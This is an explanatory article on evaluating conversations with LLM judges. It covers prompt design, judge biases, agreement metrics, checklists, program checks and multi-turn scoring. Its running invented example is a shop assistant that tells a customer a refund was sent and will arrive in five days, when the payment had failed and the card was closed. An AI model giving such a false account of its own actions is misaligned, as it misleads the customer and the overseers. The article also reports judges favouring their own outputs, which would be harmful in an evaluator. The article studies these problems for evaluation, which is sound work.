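# LLM-as-a-judge evaluation of multi-turn, retrieval-augmented, tool-calling and multilingual conversations

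## What an LLM judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM) grades the output of another. The grading model, called the *judge*, receives an output and written instructions, and returns a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", or a preference between two outputs. Developers use judges to compare models, to test a chatbot before release and to monitor it afterwards.

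LLM judges address weaknesses in two older evaluation methods. Human grading remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive. Programs such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing to run, but they count the words an output shares with a reference answer, and good answers to an open-ended question may share few words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

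### What goes into the prompt

A judge's only information about a conversation comes from its prompt. The *judge prompt* normally has five parts. The task is the question the judge must decide. The material is what the judge needs to decide it, including the user's request and the reply, and sometimes earlier messages, documents or a reference answer. The criteria define what counts as good, and written out they form a *rubric*. The scale sets the possible verdicts, which can range from pass or fail to a score out of 100. The output format specifies how the judge should write its verdict so that a program can read it. Judges don't always follow this format. Vicuna-13B, a small open model that Zheng and colleagues tested as a judge, produced unusable output in 22.5% to 78.8% of trials, depending on the wording of the prompt.

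How much do these choices matter with current models? Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the level of detail, the scale and the model across ten judges, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task the judges saw 600 answers to very hard exam questions, each with the correct answer beside it, and marked them right or wrong. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely moved with the design. What moved was the direction of the errors. Under a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked as right; under a long prompt with detailed instructions and examples, 52.4% were. The longer prompt made judges stricter without making them noticeably more accurate. (The accuracy figure itself deserves some suspicion. For 553 of the 600 items the "true" label was simply the verdict on which at least 90% of the judge designs agreed.)

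The choice of scale can also make a judge less accurate. In a second task, rating how toxic a sentence is, changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. Most of that came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because zero looks like "neutral" when it is only the midpoint. There is no agreed best scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test that scale, but they got slightly better results with fine scales than with coarse ones.

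Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. It also recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of quality. Both suggestions are sensible, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support either.

### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three forms of LLM judging. In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, or *pointwise* judging, it scores one answer on its own. In *reference-guided* judging, the prompt also contains a known good answer, called a *reference*. This form can be combined with either of the other two.

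Pairwise judging is more sensitive than single-answer grading, but it gets expensive quickly as models are added. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading needs only one call per answer, but it can miss a small difference between two good answers, and its scores may drift when the judge model changes.

The case for giving an LLM judge a reference answer rests on a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases when grading answers to elementary maths questions, at least some of which it could solve when asked separately. The wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. Asking it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6 of 20, but in many cases it then repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without showing it the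 candidates' answers, and put that solution in the judge prompt as the reference. Failures fell to 3 of 20. The reference added no outside knowledge, so the gain came entirely from having GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers under review.

Judges have improved a great deal since then. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Their tests included JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in mathematics, coding and other fields, labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the label on 66.7% of the pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, matched it on 95.6%.

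### Three biases

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it mostly favoured the first answer. The test was hard, since even a person might struggle to choose between such similar answers. When the two answers came from models of very different ability, GPT-4 was consistent in up to 98.8% of cases. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

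Position bias has shrunk in many newer judges, but not all. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same items again. Consistent verdicts across repeated runs therefore prove little, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

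*Verbosity bias* is a tendency to rate longer answers higher regardless of their quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

The 2026 evidence on whether this bias towards longer answers survives is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one judge prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges leaned towards the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter. All five correctly preferred the longer answer when the shorter was a truncated version of it. Length bias is hard to measure because longer answers are often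 better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight medical answers, but they did not hold quality fixed, so the gain could reflect bias, better answers or both.

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to determine whether this was bias. Their caution was justified, because a model that rates its own answers higher may write better answers.

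Ansari and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer, so that its quality cancels out. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The bias for an answer is the average rank the other seven judges gave it minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 1.2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Qwen 3.5 122B, which ranked its own answers above a rival's in only 30.2% of comparisons, ranked them higher than the other judges did. When the judges ranked without a rubric, the average bias was similar, at 1.26 places.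 *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference in judges that mark an output against a rubric.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It counts as self-preference only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model. This test compares answers from different models under the same judge, whereas Ansari and colleagues compare different judges on the same answer. The physicians in the Ansari study had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model's ranking of its own answer may sometimes be more accurate than the panel's. Still, a team that can choose its judge has little reason to let a model grade itself.

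### The agreement study of 2023

To test whether judges agree with people despite these biases, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. The second turn builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Then 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Each labeller covered at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, in both orders, after the researchers had tested ways to lay out the two turns in a prompt.

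GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human labellers. This result made LLM judging a respectable method, and people still quote it, often without stating the conditions under which it was measured.

Both figures leave out ties. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where random voting would give 33%. The comparison also slightly favours the judge. Suppose three labellers vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of labellers agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that sides with the majority and votes A agrees with two of the three labellers, so it scores twice as high. Zheng and colleagues point this out in an appendix and calculate that a judge that always voted with the majority would agree with individual labellers 90% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is close to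 that maximum.

More seriously, agreement depends on which models are compared. It rose from about 70% for pairs of similar ability to nearly 100% for pairs far apart, and the models tested, which ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, included many easy pairs. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot is usually judging models of similar ability, where agreement was about 70%.

### Percent agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

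The 85% is a *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. This measure is easy to understand, but it can be inflated because two raters who both choose the same label most of the time will often agree by chance.

Take 100 customer conversations that a judge and a human have each marked pass or fail.

| | Human: pass | Human: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 85 | 5 |
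| Judge: fail | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, so percent agreement is 90%. But each of them passes 90 conversations and fails 10. Had they dealt out those verdicts at random, both would have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the conversations and both would have failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% agreement with no judgment involved. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

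κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. (*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters.)

Kappa treats the two raters as equals. When the human's verdict counts as the truth, sensitivity and specificity show more directly what the judge gets wrong. If the goal is to detect failed conversations, *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge catches, here 5 of 10, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of good conversations that it passes, here 85 of 90, or 94%. This judge has 90% agreement but misses half of the failures, which are presumably what the developer was looking for. Some papers treat "pass" as the thing to detect, which swaps the two names, so it helps to check which convention a paper follows.

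A judge that passed everything would also reach 90% agreement on this sample, but its kappa would be 0 and its sensitivity 0%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends reporting the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 72% for the first judge and 50% for the lazy one, because this average, unlike kappa, does not depend on how common failures are. If the first judge graded 1,000 new conversations of which only 20 were failures, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 10 failures and raise about 54 false alarms, and its kappa would fall to about 0.21. Sensitivity and specificity are also needed to correct a measured pass rate for the judge's errors.

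Published results show the same gap between agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one dominant rating. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of only about 0.48, which they attribute to chance agreement. Chance agreement cannot fully explain that gap, because with three equally common labels it would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties are a more likely cause, since their agreement figure excludes them and their kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is always better, the average gap shrinks from 39 points to about 10. Their advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still good, provided that both numbers cover the same items.

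### Four types of conversation and one refund

MT-Bench questions are in English, stop after two turns, and need no documents or tools. Many systems people now build handle conversations that differ in one or more of these ways. In a *multi-turn* conversation, the user and the assistant exchange many messages, and a late reply may be wrong because of something the user wrote early on. In a *retrieval-augmented* conversation, the system first searches a collection of documents, and the model answers from the passages it finds. In a *tool-calling* conversation, the model, now usually called an agent, sends commands to other software, for example to look up an order or make a payment. In a *multilingual* setting, some or all of the conversations are in languages other than English.

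One invented example can illustrate all four. A customer receives a cracked kettle from an online shop and wants the 60 euros back. In the first message, the customer mentions that the bank has since closed the card used for the purchase. A few messages later, after giving the order number, the customer asks whether and when the money will arrive. The assistant replies that it has refunded the 60 euros to the original card and that the money will arrive within five working days.

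Anthropic uses a similar case, a refund for a frustrated customer, to show how a judge and ordinary programs can share the work of grading. The judge there receives plain statements to confirm or reject, such as "Resolution was clearly explained". A short base prompt for the kettle might look like this:

```
TASK: Decide whether the assistant dealt properly with the
customer's request.
MATERIAL: The customer's last message: {message}
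The assistant's reply: {reply}
CRITERION: The reply answers the question and tells the customer
what happens next.
SCALE: PASS or FAIL. Answer UNKNOWN if the material does not
settle the matter.
OUTPUT: One sentence of reasoning, then the verdict on its own line.
```

The reply is wrong in three ways, and the base prompt contains none of the information a judge would need to notice. The customer explained at the start that the card no longer exists. The shop's returns policy, which the assistant had retrieved, allows ten working days for a refund, not five. The payment system returned an error when the assistant sent the refund command, so no money is on its way. A judge with only this prompt has every reason to pass the reply, because it is clear, polite and to the point. If the customer had written in Swahili, we would also need to know whether the judge grades a Swahili reply as it would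 grade the same reply in English.

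## Three views on how far to fit a judge to the conversation

A developer could repair the base prompt for the kettle conversation in three ways. The first is to show the judge the earlier messages, the returns policy and the payment error, and trust a capable model to work out what is wrong. The second is to write questions for this particular reply, such as whether it promises the money within five working days. The third is to have a program check the refund in the payment system. A team can combine these, as Anthropic does in its own refund example. But defenders of each approach disagree about whether the judge model or the people who prepare the test should do the difficult part of the judging.

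### A capable judge with a general prompt

Under the general approach, the judge prompt changes little from one kind of conversation to the next. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) took this approach. Its prompt for two-turn conversations kept the request to act as an impartial judge and added that the evaluation should focus on the answer to the second question.

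A general judge saves work because nobody has to write anything for the individual case. Its scores are also easier to compare. If billing conversations average 3.9 out of 5 and delivery conversations 4.4 under the same criteria, the team has some reason to look at billing first. With a separate checklist for each, the gap might only mean the billing checklist is harder. A general judge can also improve without any work on the prompt. Norman and colleagues gave all their judges the same prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 still did far better on JudgeBench than the older GPT-4o.

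Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RankJudge* that practitioners gain more from switching judges than from tuning prompts. They rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 four times, and none of the rewrites made it judge as well as the older Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because they tried the rewrites on only one judge and all four gave general advice on how to judge, whereas a fitted prompt would have asked about the specific conversation. The result also suggests that judges don't improve with every release.

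Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide broader support. When their judges marked exam answers, changing the model shifted the share of errors that were too lenient by an average of 23.2 percentage points, while changing the level of detail in the prompt shifted it by 18.1. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, pairs of judges disagreed 36.5% of the time when they differed only in the model and 17.5% of the time when they differed only in prompt detail. They advise preferring minimal prompts and cheap models, and combining the verdicts of two or three different models. In their rating tasks, averaging three judges cut the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

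The same study also contains evidence against relying on the model alone. For toxicity ratings, the long prompt reduced the judges' average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points. The ranking of the models also depended on the design. GLM-5.3 came first among the ten models under four combinations of prompt and scale, and ninth under two others, so a team can't pick the best judge before choosing the prompt. The study also used single sentences and short answers, which are much easier to judge than a long conversation.

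A general prompt also has to use some particular wording, and that wording can change a judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that differed in wording but not in meaning. On all four tasks, judges agreed with themselves less often across the two wordings than when given an identical prompt again. On two of the tasks, the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practical effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test with two prompts and ten questions, concludes that "the judge" is a model and a prompt together. Scores from two teams are therefore comparable only if both use the same wording. None of this is evidence that a fitted prompt would do better, because its wording would matter too.

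### Small questions fitted to the data or the case

With questions written for the specific case, the judge can check a reply without solving the task itself. For the kettle, the developer could ask whether the reply says that the money will go to the original card, whether it promises the money within five working days, and whether it says that the refund has gone through. The reply fails if the answer to any of these is "yes". The judge doesn't need the policy, the payment log or the first message, because whoever wrote the questions has already used them. Even a small model could probably answer correctly.

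This is the reasoning behind the *instance-level rubric*, a criterion written for one test case. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used one yes-or-no question per case. With these questions, a GPT-4o judge agreed with human raters about 94% of the time, compared with 37% when it judged from the whole conversation. *Nugget* evaluation applies a similar idea to retrieved answers by having the judge look for each of the short facts, called nuggets, that a complete answer should contain.

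Writing such questions by hand is slow, so developers often have a model write them. For *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, GPT-5.2 read each conversation along with answers from three strong models, then wrote about 13 pass-or-fail criteria for it.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), changing the checklist affected the results much more than changing the judge. The main test held the judge and the outputs fixed and changed only the checklist. It used 72 reports on the security of invented cloud accounts, of which 24 were correct and 48 had one planted flaw each. With no checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report and every report that had missed a security problem, because the prompt had no instruction to check for completeness. With six hand-written checks per account, it caught all the flaws and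 passed 95.8% of the correct reports. With twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5, it again caught all the flaws but passed only 4.2% of the correct reports. Changing the judge to Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 moved these figures by a few points.

These results seem to contradict Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who found that the model mattered most. One condition in the Asgari study suggests an explanation. When the judges used a generic scale from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A vague prompt leaves the model to decide what deserves a 5, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Precise checks leave it much less to decide. (All three judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might diverge more.)

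The model-written checks did so badly because they required things the task did not, such as a recommendation for fixing each problem. The rule for combining them made this worse, because a report had to meet every check to pass. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good outputs pass all ten. In a larger version of the test, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

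A checklist written for a type of data rather than for the individual case carries the same risk. Asgari and colleagues also tested ten generic faithfulness checks on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that people had labelled for statements their source texts don't support. With the checks, the judge passed only 41.2% of the faithful responses, compared with 80.6% when it gave a verdict without them. It also caught more of the unfaithful responses, 95.0% instead of 88.1%. Many good answers failed because they contained a small inference drawn from several passages. One check forbade such inferences, but the human labellers had accepted them.

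Asking a model to review the checklist doesn't solve the problem. When Opus reviewed the hand-written security checks for gaps and ambiguity, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. To find out why, Asgari and colleagues used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. When a report must pass every check, the checks that fail it share the credit equally if the report is flawed, or the blame if it is correct. If three checks fail a report, each gets a third. Of the 186 checks that models deleted during these reviews, only 2 had any share of the blame for failing a correct report, while 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught.

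A team that lets a model write its checks therefore needs to test them on outputs that people have marked as good. A test set made up mainly of planted errors won't reveal that a checklist rejects good outputs. One of the model-written checklists passed only 5.6% of correct reports, but it would be 89% accurate on a set where nine in ten reports are flawed.

### A program wherever a program can decide

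The payment system records whether the shop has refunded the 60 euros, so a program can check that record and fail the run if there was no refund, however polite the reply was. The check costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time, whether the customer wrote in English or Swahili.

This approach is most common for tool-calling agents. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares the structure of an agent's commands with the expected ones. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the database at the end of a conversation with the required end state, which replaces "subjective and noisy human judgments" with an objective comparison. In *ToolSandbox*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) check for events that must or must not happen along the way, and they doubt that evaluation by an LLM judge alone is reliable or easy to interpret. The method is still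 used even though judges have improved. *When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which a run succeeds only if the final database state exactly matches the required one.

The drawback is that someone has to specify the right outcome in advance. Yao and colleagues wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one end state could be correct, but real customers' requests are rarely that specific. They also acknowledge that a correct database may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might process a return that the customer never confirmed. In the kettle conversation, the payment check would fail the run but would not reveal the closed card or the wrong delivery time.

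Supporters of program checks accept this and use a judge for the rest. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, proposes programs for structured output such as code, tests of citations and support for systems that retrieve documents, and human graders or an LLM judge with a rubric for open-ended prose. The boundary is not always obvious, though. A program can look for "ten working days" in a reply, but it will miss "two weeks, not counting weekends" unless someone anticipated that phrasing.

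### What changes between published templates

Companies that sell evaluation tools have had to decide how much of a judge prompt to change. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has separate prompts for single-turn and multi-turn quality. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* lists the prompts AWS uses when that model is the judge, one for each criterion. Databricks' *Evaluate conversations* describes judges that read a whole conversation. The table is organized by the five parts of a judge prompt.

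| Part of the prompt | Google Cloud: single-turn to multi-turn | AWS: one criterion to another | Databricks: custom conversation judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Still grades one reply, but the judge must review the history first | Changes each time | Grades the assistant across the conversation |
| Material | Adds the conversation history | Request and reply throughout; two prompts add a reference | The full conversation, with optional expectations |
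| Criteria | Keeps five word for word and adds two | Change each time | The developer writes them |
| Scale | Stays at 1 to 5, with new descriptions of each score | Ranges from yes or no to seven levels | The developer chooses it |
| Output format | Stays the same: a rating with an explanation | Varies between JSON, XML and plain text | The developer chooses it |

Google Cloud takes a mostly general approach. Its five shared criteria are coherence, fluency, instruction following, groundedness and verbosity. The multi-turn prompt adds "collaborativity", which covers useful follow-up questions and suggestions, and "recall", which covers using relevant information from earlier turns. A judge given the conversation history might well detect the closed card. The multi-turn prompt still lists coherence and fluency as criteria, but its descriptions of the five scores no longer mention them, apparently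 by accident, so it is unclear how many points a clumsy reply should lose.

Google's single-turn groundedness prompt requires every statement in the reply to come from the user's prompt. It has no separate field for retrieved documents, so to check the kettle reply against the returns policy, a developer would have to paste the policy into the prompt field or add a field for it.

The AWS prompts are closer to the fitted approach, but they are tailored to each criterion rather than to the conversation. Separate verdicts make it easier to see what went wrong, if someone reads them together. A reply that evades the question entirely counts as faithful by default and gets a "Yes" for following instructions, so only another criterion, such as completeness or helpfulness, would expose the evasion. Two of the prompts also don't match the material supplied with them. The prompt for correctness without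 a reference refers the judge to a reference response that isn't there. The coherence prompt covers contradictions with the conversation history, but the judge receives that history only if the developer has included it in the request.

Databricks's built-in conversation judges grade the conversation as a whole, assessing things a single reply can't show, such as whether the user became frustrated and whether the assistant had answered every question by the end. A custom judge, however, can't include both the conversation field and the field for the trace, which records the steps of the agent's run. A developer who wants one judge to compare what the assistant told the customer with what the payment system returned would have to get the tool results into the conversation some other way. Databricks labels the whole feature experimental.

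None of these templates includes instructions for grading replies in languages other than English. The AWS prompt for professional style comes closest, with an instruction to tolerate different variants of English. The three companies also don't give figures for agreement with human graders alongside their prompts, so the templates are evidence of little beyond common practice.

Commey fits the test suite to the application instead of the prompt. The suite, proposed in January 2026, has the same core for every application: a set of test cases, automatic checks, a record of prompt and model versions, and a human-reviewed sample. For a retrieval system, it also requires the correct source documents, retrieval logs, citation checks and questions that the documents can't answer. For an agent, it also requires records of the agent's steps, tool logs, the results of runs in a test environment,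 and records of who approved risky actions. This combination of a fixed core and added requirements suits all three views.

Commey also tested whether generally sensible instructions help on every task. Adding generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, raised its passes on a data-extraction task from 4 to 22 out of 30, but lowered them on a retrieval task from 26 to 9. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, so the result only suggests that a change that improves a judge on one kind of conversation should be tested on the others.

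### Five questions that divide the views

A single verdict could cover a claim, a reply or an entire conversation. Google's multi-turn prompt grades the latest reply, while a Databricks conversation judge grades the whole exchange. *MultiChallenge* uses one question about the final reply. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation, reports that no standard is universally accepted.

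The views also differ on what evidence the judge needs. A general judge needs everything that bears on the verdict. In the kettle example, that means the first message, the policy and the payment error. A judge with fitted questions may need only the reply, and a state check needs only the database. Giving the judge less to read makes its task easier, but it can't detect mistakes that nobody anticipated.

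The judge also needs a standard to apply. If the shop's policy page is out of date, an assistant that repeats it is faithful to the document but wrong about the refund. Unless a general prompt specifies faithfulness or correctness, the judge has to choose between them. Fitted questions and program checks make that choice in advance, but they also build in any mistakes their designers made.

One of the main arguments for a general judge is that its scores are comparable, but this fails across languages if the judge scores a Swahili reply lower than an equally good English one. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for such a difference, though the judge still has to understand the reply.

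A judge's reliability can be tested by checking whether it repeats its own verdicts, agrees with other judges, agrees with people, or catches planted errors. A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without any human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

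## Multi-turn conversations: what the judge should read and score

A judge needs the earlier messages to notice the closed card in the kettle conversation, and the layout of those messages in the prompt matters. On MT-Bench, a judge comparing two assistants reads two questions and four replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tests two ways of arranging them.

Zheng and colleagues first split the two turns of a conversation into separate prompts. GPT-4, the judge, had trouble locating the assistant's previous reply, and in one case it judged wrongly because it referred to the wrong text. They then put both complete conversations into one prompt, one after the other, with every message labelled, and asked the judge to focus on the second question. They report that this greatly reduced the problem, but they don't give error counts for either layout. Their printed prompt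 for scoring a single conversation against a reference includes an instruction to focus on the second answer, but their prompt for comparing two conversations doesn't, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed.

When GPT-4 was given the full conversations, it agreed with human labellers as often on the second turn as on the first. More recently, in *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5, once with only the latest user message and once with the whole conversation so far. They compared its scores with human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. With the history, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.69 on MT-Bench and from 0.57 to 0.66 on *MultiChallenge*. Some of that gain may come from the prompt's wording, because only the version with the history told the judge to mark down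 contradictions with the conversation.

### Errors that one reply can't show

*MultiChallenge* contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. Each ends with a user message that the tested model has to answer. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues wrote them around four abilities:

- **Keeping to an instruction.** A user planning a children's film festival rules out any film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Several messages later, the user asks for historical films.
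- **Using a fact the user mentioned.** A user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes.
- **Editing the right version.** A user changes a schedule several times, then asks for a change to the plan as it stood before one of those edits.
- **Staying consistent.** The assistant has explained that an e-reader must be registered after it connects to wifi. The user then suggests that the only remaining step is to choose a book, and many models agree.

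In the kettle conversation, the assistant failed to use a fact the user had mentioned, the closed card.

Whether the assistant should have asked for clarification also depends on the earlier turns, though less obviously. "When will it arrive?" is ambiguous on its own, but not if the customer has talked only about the refund. A judge that sees only the last exchange may fault the assistant for not asking a question that would have annoyed the customer.

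A judge that looks for inconsistencies can also wrongly penalize an assistant for adapting when a user changes their mind. Shil and Samui give the example of a user who replaces a coffee brand's energetic slogan with a relaxing one and then asks who the audience is. The assistant's new answer should conflict with its old one because the slogan has changed.

*Automating Dialogue Evaluation* (Ike, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2025), cited by Shil and Samui, compared GPT-4o with human judges. GPT-4o did well at judging factual accuracy and common sense but had trouble with repetition and self-contradiction, which a judge can find only by comparing turns.

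### Scoring the last reply, each reply or the whole conversation

*MultiChallenge* scores only the last reply. Every model receives the same history, so differences in score come from that reply alone. But other models wrote the earlier replies, so a test with a fixed history can't show whether an assistant recovers from its own mistakes, as it has to in real use.

MT-Bench scores both replies in a two-turn conversation. Each model answers the follow-up after its own first answer, the judge rates each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. Scoring every reply shows where a conversation went wrong, but the judge has more to read as conversations grow. If it rereads the history each time, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns of text for a conversation with ten turns of equal length, instead of 10.

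Averaging can also hide a serious error. Suppose a judge scores ten replies from 1 to 5. Nine get a 5, and one gets a 1 because it promises a refund that will never come. The average is (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6. A conversation in which every reply gets a 4 averages 4.0, so the conversation with the false promise ranks higher. If the conversation had thirty replies and the other 29 got a 5, the average would be 4.87.

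Using the lowest score instead of the average solves this problem, but a single false alarm can then fail the whole conversation, so small error rates add up, as they do with long checklists. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of good replies would reject about 40% of flawless ten-turn conversations, if its errors are independent.

Shil and Samui use a more elaborate formula. Each reply gets a score between 0 and 1, capped at 0.4 if it clearly contradicts an earlier one. Later replies count for more, and the formula adds a bonus or penalty for the trend. With their published settings, a ten-turn conversation that scores 0.9 throughout gets 0.90 overall. If the last reply drops to 0.4, the total falls to 0.74. If the second reply drops to 0.4 instead, the total is 0.91, slightly higher than with no failure, because the formula counts everything afterwards as an improvement, even if a customer has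 already acted on the bad reply.

A judge can also score the whole conversation at once, using a scale that limits how much good replies can offset bad ones. *RankJudge* (Tang et al.) uses such a scale. A score of 10 means that every reply is clean, 4 to 6 means that one reply has a clear but moderate flaw, and 1 to 3 means a severe flaw or several bad replies. A conversation with a severe flaw therefore scores at most 3, even if it has nine good replies. The judge still has to decide which errors are severe, so its prompt should list them. For a shop, the list should probably include false statements about money.

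The choice of unit also determines whether the judge can use later messages to grade an earlier answer. A system that monitors live conversations has only the messages sent so far, but a judge that grades afterwards can also read how the customer responded. A response such as "I told you that card is closed" makes the error easy to find. Later messages can also mislead the judge, since customers sometimes complain about correct answers.

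### One question per conversation

In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave GPT-4o the full conversation and the pass and fail criteria for the ability under test. Its agreement with human raters was 36% or 37% (the paper's text and table differ slightly). Using yes-or-no questions raised agreement to 94%. The improvement was similar for all four abilities, from a range of 31% (staying consistent) to 44% (keeping to an instruction) without the questions to between 92% and 95% with them.

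The 36% seems to be plain percent agreement with human raters. If so, the judge with the full history did worse than a judge that failed every reply without reading it, which would have matched the raters about 77% of the time because they passed only about 23% of the replies. The judge with the full history must also have passed at least half of the replies they failed. Working backwards from 37%, it caught between 18% and 49% of them. The 94% remains high after correcting for chance, corresponding to a kappa of roughly 0.83 given the pass rates under each method.

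For the dessert conversation, the question is whether any of the suggested recipes contain nuts. GPT-4o can answer it from the final reply alone. Doing so requires knowing that marzipan is made from almonds, but not remembering the girlfriend or working out that her allergy matters.

The conversations were also unusually hard for this judge. A conversation entered the benchmark only if at least three of six models failed it, and GPT-4o, one of the six, passed just 12.5% of them. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that a model that can't answer these conversations can't be trusted to grade the answers either. A judge would presumably do much better than 36% on ordinary conversations, and a newer judge might do so on these. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also tried Claude as the judge and reached the same conclusion, but they don't give separate figures for it.

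Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations for which even the yes-or-no question was too hard for current models, and are keeping them private until judges improve. This selection also favours the questions, because the 94% applies only to conversations whose questions the judge could be expected to answer.

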